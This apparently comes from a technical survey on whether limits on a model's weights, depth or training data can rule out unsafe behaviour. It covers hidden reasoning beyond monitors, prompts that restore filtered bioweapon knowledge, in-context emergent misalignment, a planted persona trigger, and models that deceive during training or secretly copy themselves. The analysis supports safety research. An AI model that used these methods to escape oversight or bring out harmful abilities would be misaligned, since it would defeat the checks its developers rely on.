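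The figures also depend on how analysts count. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get an upper bound of 1,954, less than half the earlier figure of 4,490, because they allow any gate that combines two 32-bit numbers and arrange the calculation more efficiently. They therefore recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

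By one count, no open-source model with a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. If past trends continue, depth will grow by only about 22 percent a year and take more than three years to double. A looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before each token, could match that doubling by running them twice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the computation depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

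A high depth figure doesn't always mean that a model can do much hidden reasoning. About 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from repeatedly rescaling sets of 16 numbers, which involves no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

A low figure can be misleading too, because the rule classifies tokens by where they came from, regardless of whether anyone understands them. If a model's chain of thought turns into gibberish during ordinary training, its tokens still count as readable. The calculation also leaves out computers that the model uses as tools. A program that runs for an hour adds nothing to the model's calculated depth, even if only the code and the result appear in the text.

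No theorem guarantees that the reasoning text is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The theorems of He and colleagues hold whether or not people can read the chain. If we gave the 120 cup arrangements new names at random and adjusted the weights to match, the model would track the cups just as well, but nobody without the list of names could follow its work. Readability depends on the weights that training produces, so the bound on depth, which holds for all weights, can't guarantee it.

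It is also unclear how low the depth would have to be. Sheffield and colleagues hope that many dangerous tasks, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of an AI system, take more serial reasoning than a model can do between tokens. They accept that a model can do some bad things without much hidden reasoning, and they don't calculate how many steps any dangerous task needs.

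## Can a prompt turn fixed weights into a different function?

Strictly speaking it can't, but it can make the same weights behave in a vast number of ways. Once training ends, a language model computes one function f_θ(p, q), where θ stands for the weights, p for the prompt and q for the query. Changing p doesn't change f_θ. But if someone fixes p and varies only q, the model computes a function of q alone, and another p can give another function. The effective class is the set of all these functions:

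E_θ = { q ↦ f_θ(p, q) : p is a prompt that the system accepts }.

Suppose a boiler controller takes two inputs, a setting a and a pressure x, and shuts the boiler off when x ≥ a. It has no adjustable weights, so its hypothesis class contains a single function of (a, x). But an operator who can enter any a can select any threshold rule, including h_15, which keeps the boiler running at 12 bar. Restricting what training can select doesn't prevent this, because the controller isn't trained. The cap has to apply to the setting, for instance by replacing a with min(a, 10).

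A class-wide guarantee holds under any prompt if it covers every pair (p, q), whereas a guarantee that covers only one prompt no longer applies when the prompt changes. The insulin pump has the first kind, because its final layer keeps the rate between 0 and 5 units an hour whatever text anyone adds to the input.

The line between prompt and query is also a convention. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, point out that a transformer processes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's text and the model's own reply as tokens in one sequence, with no separation between them. Fixing the system prompt therefore doesn't reduce the effective class to one function, because a user can start the query with further instructions.

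### One set of weights for every program

The effective class can include every computable function. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that there is a single finite transformer, Γ, such that for every computable function φ, some prompt makes Γ compute φ(x) for every input x. Γ's weights are the same for every φ, whereas in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of Turing machines, the weights depend on the machine.

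The prompt is a program in a small language that Qiu and colleagues designed. The program runs on an imaginary machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s, called A and B, each with a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. An instruction can move a head one cell, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the cell under a head holds a certain digit, or halt. A program can have any number of instructions but the alphabet must stay finite, so the prompt gives the length of a jump by repeating a plus or minus token. The whole alphabet has 23 tokens. A very short program might be:

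1. Move head A one cell to the right.
2. If the cell under head A holds a 1, go back one instruction.
3. Halt.

This finds the end of a row of 1s. As a prompt, it takes seven tokens, including a start token and an end token.

Γ runs the program by writing a chain of thought that records every step. If tape A holds three 1s followed by a 0, the head moves three times and the program jumps back twice, which takes 11 tokens to record. With a thousand 1s, the same prompt produces a record of 3,999 tokens. Γ uses this record to compute which digit is under a head, much as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. The input x arrives in the same format, as a record of steps that write x onto tape A.

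The proof needs the chain because a single pass of Γ over N tokens takes only about N² operations, and some computable functions require far more than that by any method. Γ needs on the order of t tokens for a calculation that takes t steps on a two-tape Turing machine, and on the order of t log t if the machine has more tapes. A cap on the length of the chain therefore limits what a prompt can make Γ compute.

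Without such a cap, Rice's theorem applies to prompts, so no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether the resulting function is safe. Knowing all of Γ's weights wouldn't help, because they only describe an interpreter, and whether the system does harm depends on the program the interpreter runs.

However, Qiu and colleagues designed the weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic and attention only to the highest-scoring positions. Training doesn't have to produce anything like Γ. For example, a transformer whose weights are all zero ignores its prompt, so its effective class has one member. The theorem therefore shows that the transformer architecture alone doesn't limit the effective class, but not how large that class is for any particular trained model.

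### Prompts that contain a network

A prompt can also hold the weights of another neural network. Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, built a seven-layer transformer that can run any ReLU network of a fixed width, however many layers that network has. They rely on the fact that a matrix W of rank r is a sum of r simple pieces:

W = Σ_k v_k u_kᵀ, for k = 1 to r.

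Each pair of prompt tokens stores one v_k and one u_k. To apply the first layer to data z, the transformer computes each dot product u_k · z, multiplies v_k by it, and adds up the results, which gives Wz. It then applies the activation and writes the result as a new token. That token is the input to the next emulated layer, so the transformer generates one token per layer. A network with ten layers of 100 neurons needs at most 2,000 prompt tokens.

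This undermines any safety argument that relies on frozen weights alone. Someone could train a separate network on any data and put its weights in the prompt. The fixed transformer would then reproduce that network's outputs exactly, no matter how carefully the transformer's developers had trained it.

The prompt in this construction is a soft prompt, made of arbitrary vectors that need not correspond to any words. The generated tokens are vectors too, so the calculation never passes through readable text. Nakada and colleagues also proved that smoother functions need shorter prompts. If a function of p variables has β continuous derivatives, a prompt of T tokens can reduce the largest error to roughly T^(−2β/p). With an unusual activation in the first layer, 18,144 tokens are enough to approximate any continuous function of three variables to any accuracy, but this again requires numbers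 of unlimited precision.

A prompt author doesn't have to know any weights if the fixed transformer can learn from examples. In *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) constructed a single transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class. Its prompt contains N inputs, a noisy value of the target function at each, and a new input. The transformer has a fixed list of features, chosen so that each function in the class is close to a weighted sum of them. Its layers fit the weights to the examples. One part of the error shrinks as 1/√N. The rest depends on the number of layers and features, which no prompt can change.

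In this arrangement, whoever supplies the examples chooses a function from the class the designer has set. Previously, a saboteur could affect the boiler controller only by mislabelling its training logs. Now they could also do so while it is running, by mislabelling examples in the prompt.

### Random weights

The constructions so far depend on carefully chosen weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) instead studies a transformer with one attention layer whose weights are random and never trained. It proves that, with probability 1, this transformer can approximate any function in a broad class given the right soft prompt.

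The prompt makes it imitate kernel regression, a classical way of predicting from examples. Given n points x_i with known values y_i, the prediction at a new point x is a weighted average:

K(x) = Σ_i w_i y_i / Σ_i w_i, where w_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²).

Nearby points count for more, and h controls how quickly their influence fades with distance. Attention also computes a weighted average, in which each weight is the exponential of a score. To make the two averages match, Hsu and Lai expand the exponent:

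−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h² = x · x_i / h² − ‖x_i‖² / 2h² − ‖x‖² / 2h².

The last term is the same for every i, so it cancels out of the fraction. What remains is a linear function of x plus a constant, and the attention score between the query x and a prompt vector p_i has the same form. Each p_i therefore has to satisfy three conditions:

- the slopes of its score equal x_i / h², which takes one equation per measurement
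- the constant in its score equals −‖x_i‖² / 2h²
- the value that attention reads from it equals y_i.

With three measurements, this makes five linear equations. If the transformer's vectors have 256 entries, as in most of Hsu and Lai's experiments, there are 256 unknowns. Random weights make the equations independent with probability 1, so a solution exists. The query also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average. Hsu and Lai make this term negligible by adding the same large constant to the score of every prompt vector.

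Without a prompt, this transformer can compute only linear functions plus a constant, whatever its weights are, because a lone query attends only to itself. An engineer could use that to guarantee, for example, that for every model in the class, as one measurement rises, the output always rises, always falls or stays the same. That guarantee fails for almost every setting of the weights once someone can insert prompt vectors.

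The theorem covers Hölder functions, which satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^α for some constant L and some α between 0 and 1. An α of 1 means that the slope is bounded. With n prompt vectors, the average squared error falls as

n^(−2α/(2α+d)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs really vary, which can be smaller than the number of measurements. For α = 1, the difference between 2 and 20 dimensions is enormous:

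| | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/11) |
| Value of the rate for 10,000 prompt vectors | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Increase in prompt length that cuts the rate to a tenth | 100 times | 100 billion times |

The logarithmic factors make the bound for 20 dimensions even weaker. So the approximation is universal in principle, but the prompt would be impossibly long for a function of 20 variables that has nothing more than a bounded slope. No method that learns from n noisy examples can have a substantially better rate across the whole class. Hsu and Lai leave open whether a prompt could do equally well with fewer than one vector per example.

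An attacker using this method would need to know the weights, because they appear in the equations, and be able to feed vectors directly into the model. Someone with that much access can often change the weights too, so they gain little from a soft prompt. The theorem doesn't cover users who can only enter text.

### Counting prompts

There are only finitely many text prompts of a given length. If the vocabulary V contains |V| tokens, there are |V|^n prompts of n tokens, so they produce at most |V|^n functions. This assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. For yes-or-no answers, this count limits the VC dimension, as it did for the 64-bit sin(ax) rules:

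VC dimension of E_θ ≤ n log₂|V|.

The limit is about 16,600 for prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The same kind of count gives a limit of 128 billion for training the network with 8 billion parameters.

Petrov and colleagues show how much this excludes with a small case in which the prompt, the query and the reply are each one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100,000 ways to assign a reply to every query, and the prompt can select at most 100,000 of them. In a transformer they constructed, a single soft token can select any of the assignments, because its vector has one entry for each possible query and stores the reply there. Limited precision restricts soft prompts too, but much less. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many as an ordinary token from this vocabulary.

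The counting limit helps in judging accuracy. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats text prompts as a hypothesis class and proves a uniform convergence result. If the number of test examples is much larger than the number of tokens in the prompt, any prompt will do about as well on new inputs from the same distribution as it did in the tests.

Test results can be worthless when the prompt is long compared with the test set. Yu and colleagues proved that there are transformers and distributions for which a long enough prompt can memorise almost any sample. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a sample of 1,000 tasks, their formula gives a prompt length of 574 tokens. For at least 99 percent of samples, some prompt of that length solves all 1,000 tasks but fails on at least 99 percent of the distribution. This is a worst case, but a developer who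 keeps rewording a long system prompt until it passes every test has reason to be wary of it.

The limit, like the earlier count of a network's functions, is much less useful for excluding harm, because harmful functions can be simple. For Γ, prompt length depends on program length, so a cap on prompt length excludes only functions that have no short program.

### What a prefix cannot change

Some limits on prompting come from the way attention works. Suppose a token gives 60 percent of its attention to one part of the text and 20 percent to each of two others. Someone then places a soft prefix, a set of extra vectors, before the text, and the prefix takes half of the attention. The other shares drop to 30, 10 and 10 percent, but their ratio is still 3 to 1 to 1. Petrov and colleagues proved that this holds for any prefix. With a single prefix vector, the attention output at position i changes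 from t_i to

(1 − a_i) t_i + a_i v,

where a_i is the share of attention that the prefix takes and v is a vector that doesn't depend on the text. The prefix can shrink the old output and push it towards v, but it can't make the layer favour a different part of the text.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills a model learned in training but can't teach it a task that requires new attention patterns. Changing the weights can teach such a task, even with the same number of adjustable values.

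The fixed ratio holds for every prefix and every setting of the weights, but only within one attention layer whose other inputs stay the same. The push towards v changes what the next layer receives, so attention there can shift. The universal constructions are also consistent with the limit, because their weights already contain all the attention patterns they need. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) questions whether the limit explains why prefixes often work poorly in practice, noting that attention patterns change more as the prefix gets longer. It instead describes a trade-off in which a short prefix has little effect on a long input and a long prefix reduces the influence of the input.

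*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a transformer and two training examples that it cannot fit with any soft prompt, however long. Adjusting its feed-forward weights is enough to fit them.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) derives limits on prompting from the tasks a model was trained on. A network trained on many tasks comes to behave like a Bayesian predictor, which starts from the range of tasks in its training and uses the prompt to narrow that range. If every coin in training landed heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, an ideal predictor would never put the chance of heads above 80 percent, whatever sequence of flips the prompt contained. Making it correctly predict a coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time would require changing the weights.

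If language models behaved this way, a prompt could not bring out a kind of behaviour that was entirely absent from training. But their training text describes many harmful acts, so a prompt might still bring those out. Wolf and colleagues argued in 2023 that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can make that behaviour likely. Real networks may also depart from the ideal when a prompt is unlike anything in the training data.

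### Prompts that are too short or too long

Yu and colleagues also found that a text prompt's effect fades as the answer grows, because ordinary softmax attention spreads some weight over the whole context. They measure performance by the average loss per token, which is low when the model gives the desired text a high probability. If the answer is long enough compared with the prompt, this loss is almost the same with or without the prompt.

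Very long prompts have the opposite problem. When the prompt is far longer than the query and the answer, the model gives nearly the same probabilities for any two queries of the same length that end in the same token, so the prompt largely determines the answer. Yu and colleagues show that some transformers avoid both problems if the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's. Qiu and colleagues' transformer avoids these limits because its attention can stay entirely on one token however long the context becomes.

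Neither problem gives much protection against misuse. If a short prompt changes the average loss by only 0.01 per token, the total change over a 10,000-token answer is 100, which can make the whole answer e^100 (about 10^43) times more likely. The theorem also compares predictions that follow the same earlier text, but a short prompt might change only the first sentence of a reply, and the model would then continue from that sentence. If a very long prompt makes the model ignore the query, it still works for an attacker who wants the same harmful output whatever the user asks.

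The difficulty of finding a harmful prompt is also a weak safeguard. Yu and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt up to a set length makes a given transformer give a particular answer to a particular query. An attacker may face a very long search in the worst case, but needs only one prompt for one model, which may be easy to find. A developer who wants a guarantee has to show that no such prompt exists, which is also intractable in the worst case if P ≠ NP. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^50 ten-token prompts, too many to test one by one.

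Developers can keep the effective class small by restricting which prompts the system accepts. If hospital staff can choose only from 50 approved prompts, and each query is a few numeric sensor readings, the effective class has at most 50 members and engineers can examine each one. But if staff can also enter free-text notes, anything they type joins the same sequence of tokens and can act as a new prompt.

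## How far does context take trained models in practice?

Context mostly selects among abilities a model already has, though a model trained on varied enough tasks can also handle some tasks that were not in its training. The universality proofs in the previous section apply to models with suitable weights, so they don't show how much prompts can do with the weights that ordinary training produces. Researchers study that question as in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task using material in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

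### The standard experiment

Most controlled studies follow a design that Garg and colleagues used in 2022. The researcher picks a family of functions, such as all linear functions of 20 measurements. To make a training sequence, the researcher draws one function f from the family and some random inputs, and writes out

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, x_n, f(x_n), x_{n+1}.

The transformer predicts each output from the pairs before it, and training reduces the squared error. Each sequence uses a different function f, so learning any single function doesn't help. After training, the researcher freezes the weights and tests the model on functions that weren't in its training data. If the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and then the input 4, a model that has learned to fit straight lines predicts 12.

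*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) recounts that Garg's transformers, trained on linear functions, predicted unseen linear functions as well as the best standard methods. Transformers trained on decision trees or small ReLU networks did equally well on new members of those families. This training directly rewards a large effective class within the family, so the models' success is unsurprising.

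Raventós and colleagues showed in 2023 that even this depends on how many functions the training includes. Suppose training used only y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt then gives examples of y = 2.5x. A memorising predictor considers only the functions it has seen, and weights each by how well it fits the examples:

prediction = Σ_w p(w | examples) f_w(x), summed over the functions w seen in training.

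After enough examples, the predictor puts nearly all its weight on 3x, so it predicts 12 at x = 4. A generalising predictor instead considers every slope, estimates 2.5 from the examples, and predicts 10.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn. With few training tasks, the models behaved like memorising predictors, and with many, like generalising ones. With an intermediate number, they first generalised and then shifted to memorising as training continued. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it gets more complex with every task added, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. A model's effective class can therefore shrink during training while its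 hypothesis class stays the same.

### Outside the training families

Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model with 9.5 million parameters on a mixture of two kinds of linear function: dense functions, which depend on all 20 measurements, and sparse functions, which depend on only two. From 16 examples, the model identified the kind of function and predicted about as well as a model trained on that kind alone. A model trained only on sparse functions did poorly on dense ones, even though both kinds are linear.

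They then trained a model on straight lines and sine waves. It did well when the examples came from a line or a wave, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of the two in which both contributed substantially. It also did badly on waves whose frequencies had been extremely rare in training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, on quadratic functions and on small ReLU networks, then tested each model on the other families. Given enough examples, each model's error approached that of a function from its own training family fitted to the same examples. So a model trained on lines responds to a curve with roughly the best-fitting line. For example, the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on y = x², but the best-fitting line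 through the origin is flat. It predicts 0 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9.

People sometimes cite tasks with meaningless labels as evidence that language models learn new tasks in context. For example, a prompt might label positive film reviews "foo" and negative ones "bar", a pairing the model has probably never seen. Wang and colleagues found that small transformers can learn to do such tasks by training on many different labels. The model finds an example similar to the query and copies its label. This stopped working when the labels followed a rule from a family outside the training data, even if the right label was in the prompt.

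Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, was also tested on a task it was very unlikely to have seen. A random linear rule assigned each word to one of ten label words, and the model had to work out the rule from examples. It got about 10 percent right, no better than guessing. It did much better when it only had to find an earlier occurrence of the same word and copy its label. A transformer can learn the rule task, since a GPT-2 trained on it succeeded. But Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about the much stronger models now in use.

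Trained models can handle some new combinations of familiar operations but not others. *BDH-CQ* (2026) tested a model that reasons in hidden states on tasks that combined two operations on coloured layouts. The model solved all 72 tasks that combined rotation with relocation, 47 of 72 that combined reflection with relocation, and none of 72 that combined a colour swap with relocation. It solved only 26 of 72 tasks that used a colour swap alone, so its failure on the colour-swap combinations partly reflects that weakness. But the reflection result suggests that a developer can't predict from a list of a model's separate abilities which combinations it will perform when prompted.

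### The role of task diversity

Experiments so far suggest that context rarely takes a model beyond what it was trained on. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found conditions under which it does. Their tasks were linear functions y = w · x, where w is a ten-dimensional vector of length 1. In training, w always lay within an angle φ of one fixed direction. They trained 12 models, with φ ranging from 15 to 180 degrees, and tested each model on vectors at every angle from the fixed direction.

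When φ was below about 120 degrees, a model did well on directions inside the training range and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, it did about equally well on all directions, including those left out of training. With noise added to the outputs, the change happened at about 135 degrees. Similar changes occurred with non-linear functions.

The 120-degree figure makes the result look stronger than it is. In ten dimensions, about 94 percent of all directions lie within 120 degrees of any given one, so the models generalised fully only when training had left out a small share of directions. But models trained within 45 degrees, a range that covers less than 1 percent of all directions, still had some success on directions far outside it.

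This success weakens the earlier argument, which treats a trained network as an ideal Bayesian predictor that no prompt can take outside its range of training tasks. On distant directions, Goddard's transformers did better than this ideal predictor because they hadn't learned to imitate it. A developer therefore can't rely on the Bayesian argument to show that functions left out of the training data are also outside the effective class. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly proves that a transformer trained on diverse tasks can have negligible error on a task to which the training distribution gives zero density.

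Wang and colleagues also tried more varied training, but it didn't help their models with unfamiliar families of functions. This is compatible with Goddard's finding because all of Goddard's test functions were linear. A model that had learned a general method for fitting linear functions could handle any of them, but that method doesn't work for quadratic functions.

### Looking up a function or reading it from the prompt

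In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits inside small transformers to find out how they adapt. They trained the models on sequences from K different Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten symbols and its own table of those probabilities.

One circuit memorises. It works out from the sequence which of the K chains it is seeing, then retrieves that chain's probabilities from the weights. Another circuit, called an induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checks what came next each time. If the current symbol is C, and so far A has followed C three times and F once, the circuit predicts A with a probability of about 75 percent. This works for any chain, whether or not it was in the training data. (Gibson and colleagues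 also found simpler versions of both strategies, which use only how often each symbol occurs.)

Which circuit the network ends up with depends on K. Below a first threshold, it ends up with the memorising circuit. Between the first threshold and a second, it learns the induction head but replaces it with the memorising circuit if training goes on long enough. Above the second, it keeps the induction head. Gibson and colleagues explain the first threshold as a race between circuits that form at different speeds. They suggest that the second reflects how many chains the network can store and reliably retrieve.

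With the memorising circuit, the prompt can only select from a list of K functions, whereas the induction head takes the function from the prompt itself and the weights supply only a general procedure for applying it. This difference helps to explain why the other experiments got different results on new functions. A prompt can make a model compute a function that training never included if training produced a procedure that covers it, and a procedure as simple as "predict what came next last time" covers a great many functions.

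### Paying for a richer predictor

A learner that has only needed simple rules may meet data that none of them fit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what models do then in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* In their task, 16 positions in a row each have a label of 0 or 1, and noise flips 8 percent of the labels. The rule behind the labels can be a threshold or an interval, like the boiler rules discussed earlier. An interval from l to u looks like a threshold at l until someone checks a position above u.

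In this paper, "expanding" means switching to a richer, ready-made predictor that considers interval rules as well as thresholds. It doesn't mean that the model's hypothesis class or effective class grows. Instead of expanding, the learner can patch one position as an exception, or wait. Expanding incurs a penalty, c_E, and patching incurs a smaller one, c_p. The learner's score is the quality of its predictions minus its penalties.

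Strong evidence for an interval isn't enough to make expanding worthwhile. Li and colleagues show that it beats patching when

n · g · H > c_E − c_p,

where n is the number of positions that the interval rule covers but no patch does, g is the expected loss per round from each of them, and H is the number of rounds left. If n is 2, g is 0.1 and the price difference is 4, expanding pays with 30 rounds left (6 is more than 4) but not with 10 (2 is less than 4).

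Small transformers trained to maximise this payoff learned to expand at nearly the right times. They lost 0.04 to 0.09 units of log score per episode compared with a policy based on exact probabilities. A policy that expands whenever the evidence passes a fixed level lost 1.19.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers only to predict labels. Interval rules generated 25 percent of the training episodes for some models, 2 percent for others, and none for the rest. In tests with an interval, the models trained with intervals changed their predictions sharply at u, where the rule changes. The models trained without them also reacted strongly to the unexpected labels, but as if the threshold had moved, changing their predictions well below u, where no change was needed. Examples of an interval in the prompt didn't lead these models to predict as if the rule were an interval.

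Later training can suppress a family without erasing it. The researchers took models that had learned about intervals and trained them for another 20,000 steps on data without any. Afterwards, the models behaved as if only about one episode in 25 million involved an interval. But the researchers could still read the evidence for an interval from the models' activations, and 200 to 600 steps on the original data restored the old behaviour.

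Li and colleagues then tested language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families. In every model, the label predictions had moved towards the interval rule at 53 to 65 percent of the points where the ideal policy would expand. Yet when asked what to do at these points, ten of the thirteen models never chose to expand, and the other three models' choices didn't follow their predictions. Pointing out the failures in the prompt made no difference.

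The language models' predictions were also poor. When three positions broke the threshold rule, the predictions moved by between 9 and 43 percent of the ideal amount. Like those of the small transformers trained without intervals, they showed no sharp change at u. The predictions shifted in response to the violations but did not follow the rule that would explain them.

When the prompt stated how much expanding would gain per round, most models became more willing to expand as the stated gain rose, but ignored the price and the number of rounds left. Three models that could reason before answering weighed all of these in about the right proportions. When they had to estimate the gain themselves, only one of the three, Qwen 3 8B, finished its reasoning, and it didn't succeed. Larger models may well do better. A 32-billion-parameter model, tested without reasoning, took some account of the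 price and the rounds left, but its decisions still didn't depend on whether the data came from an interval.

### Knowledge that comes back in the prompt

Developers sometimes try to make a model safer by removing dangerous knowledge, either by filtering the training data or by "unlearning" it after training. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a prompt can undo this. In their example, a developer removes everything about tigers from a model. The model still has the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs to reason about other things, such as zebras. If a user writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would damage the model's ability to reason about zebras.

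In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, and X̂ the questions that rely on the removed knowledge. The worry is that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

This applies even to perfect unlearning, where the model behaves as if it had never seen the removed data. Shumailov and colleagues argue this without an experiment, and conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

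In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out biology documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their strongest filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36 percent in the final one. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, with no apparent loss of other abilities. They were also resistant to attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

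A prompt restored the missing knowledge with far less effort. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract containing the answer, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A second method, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text. Models that combined this with filtering often failed to give the answer even with the abstract in the prompt. But no defence the researchers tried held up when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

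This test measures reading more than expertise, because the questions were designed to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. The paper also points out that a person who can find the right text can read it without a model's help. The 1,000 questions don't test whether a filtered model could use a textbook in its prompt to plan something the textbook doesn't spell out, which would be more worrying.

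*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a better filter, which removes individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. The largest model trained this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. But such filters aim to preserve general reading and reasoning, and the filtered models in the open-book test needed little beyond those skills.

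Prompts may be able to elicit some ability in a subject that appears only rarely in the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 was trained on English documents with an occasional French phrase. Prompts could still elicit some basic French.

### Bad examples that spread

Prompts can also change how a model behaves on subjects they don't mention. Researchers first observed this kind of spread, which they call emergent misalignment, in fine-tuned models. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as reckless advice on a single subject, may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues found in 2025 that bad examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any change to the weights. They explained it as a conflict between behaving safely and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the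 effect stronger.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the harmful text itself or the way the prompt presents it causes this. They took eight reckless answers to questions about finance or extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented these answers and their questions as earlier exchanges, followed by a new question. Another included the same answers word for word as documents to consult. The researchers then asked 64 other questions. A second model judged the replies, and people checked a sample.

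Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.0 percentage points more often when the finance examples appeared as replies than when the same text appeared as documents. The difference was 31.6 points with the sports examples. With documents, the rate was below 1 percent. The effect extended to 35 questions unrelated to money or physical risk, where the rates with replies were 28.6 percent for finance and 31.4 percent for sports. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, for instance, the model advised the user to cut off existing sources of support.

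An instruction could also make the documents dangerous. When Liu and colleagues told the model to continue in the style of the text, the rate for documents about finance rose from 0 to 68.0 percent. The same instruction had no effect when the documents contained sensible advice, so the increase required both bad examples and an instruction to continue in their style.

Susceptibility varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect of 10.9 points with the finance examples, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several open-weight models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. For Gemini, the finance examples had the strongest effect when the prompt contained two to eight of them. The effect weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often.

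A system message that described the text as untrusted evidence also reduced misaligned answers, from 40–56 percent to 0 out of 105 in each test. The defence is promising, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who adapt their prompts to get round it.

Harmless examples can also make a model less aligned. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*) gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, written as first-person answers that didn't name him. With about six facts in the prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. With about ten, it did so consistently, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 was more resistant, and its score stayed between 70 and 80 even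 with 32 facts.

Berczi and colleagues also planted a trigger this way. They put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then took on the Hitler persona almost every time a question had the tags, and stayed much closer to a normal assistant otherwise. Inspecting the weights before deployment could not have revealed this trigger, because it existed only in the prompt.

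The method failed with three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and names of birds, even with 90 examples in the prompt. In earlier work, fine-tuning on the same sets had changed models' behaviour broadly. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt works only if it points to a well-known character. If so, the facts about Hitler selected a character that the model had already learned from its training data, rather than teaching it anything.

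### Selection, combination and new functions

The evidence for selection is by far the strongest, and selection is enough for many kinds of harm. Eight pieces of bad financial advice contain no information about loneliness, so whatever Gemini needed to give bad advice on that subject must already have been in its weights. Retraining could in principle make such behaviour harder to select, and the differences between models suggest that developers have some control over this. But the resistant models passed tests on a limited set of prompts, and a guarantee for the whole class would have to cover every prompt.

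The open-book result shows a different kind of widening, in which the prompt supplied facts that the weights lacked. Filtering training data changes what a model can do unaided, but it restricts the effective class much less, because anyone who can put the missing text in the prompt can combine it with the model's general abilities. Tests of a filtered model should therefore include prompts that contain the filtered material.

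Prompts can get a model to compute functions absent from its training when it has learned a general procedure that covers them, but in these experiments they didn't give a model a whole new family of rules. We can't rely on this limit for safety, because most of the failures involved small models that had to answer immediately, and a model that can write out its reasoning may be able to follow a procedure that the prompt describes in words. Large language models have also learned so many general procedures that nobody can list the functions they cover.

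## Can a restriction keep out learned goal-seeking?

A tight enough restriction can keep out learned goal-seeking, but nobody knows of one that provably excludes the dangerous kind and still leaves a model able to do difficult, open-ended work. Training might produce a model that works towards a goal its developers never chose. The deceptive models discussed earlier, which behave well only in training, would be one example.

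### Learned optimizers

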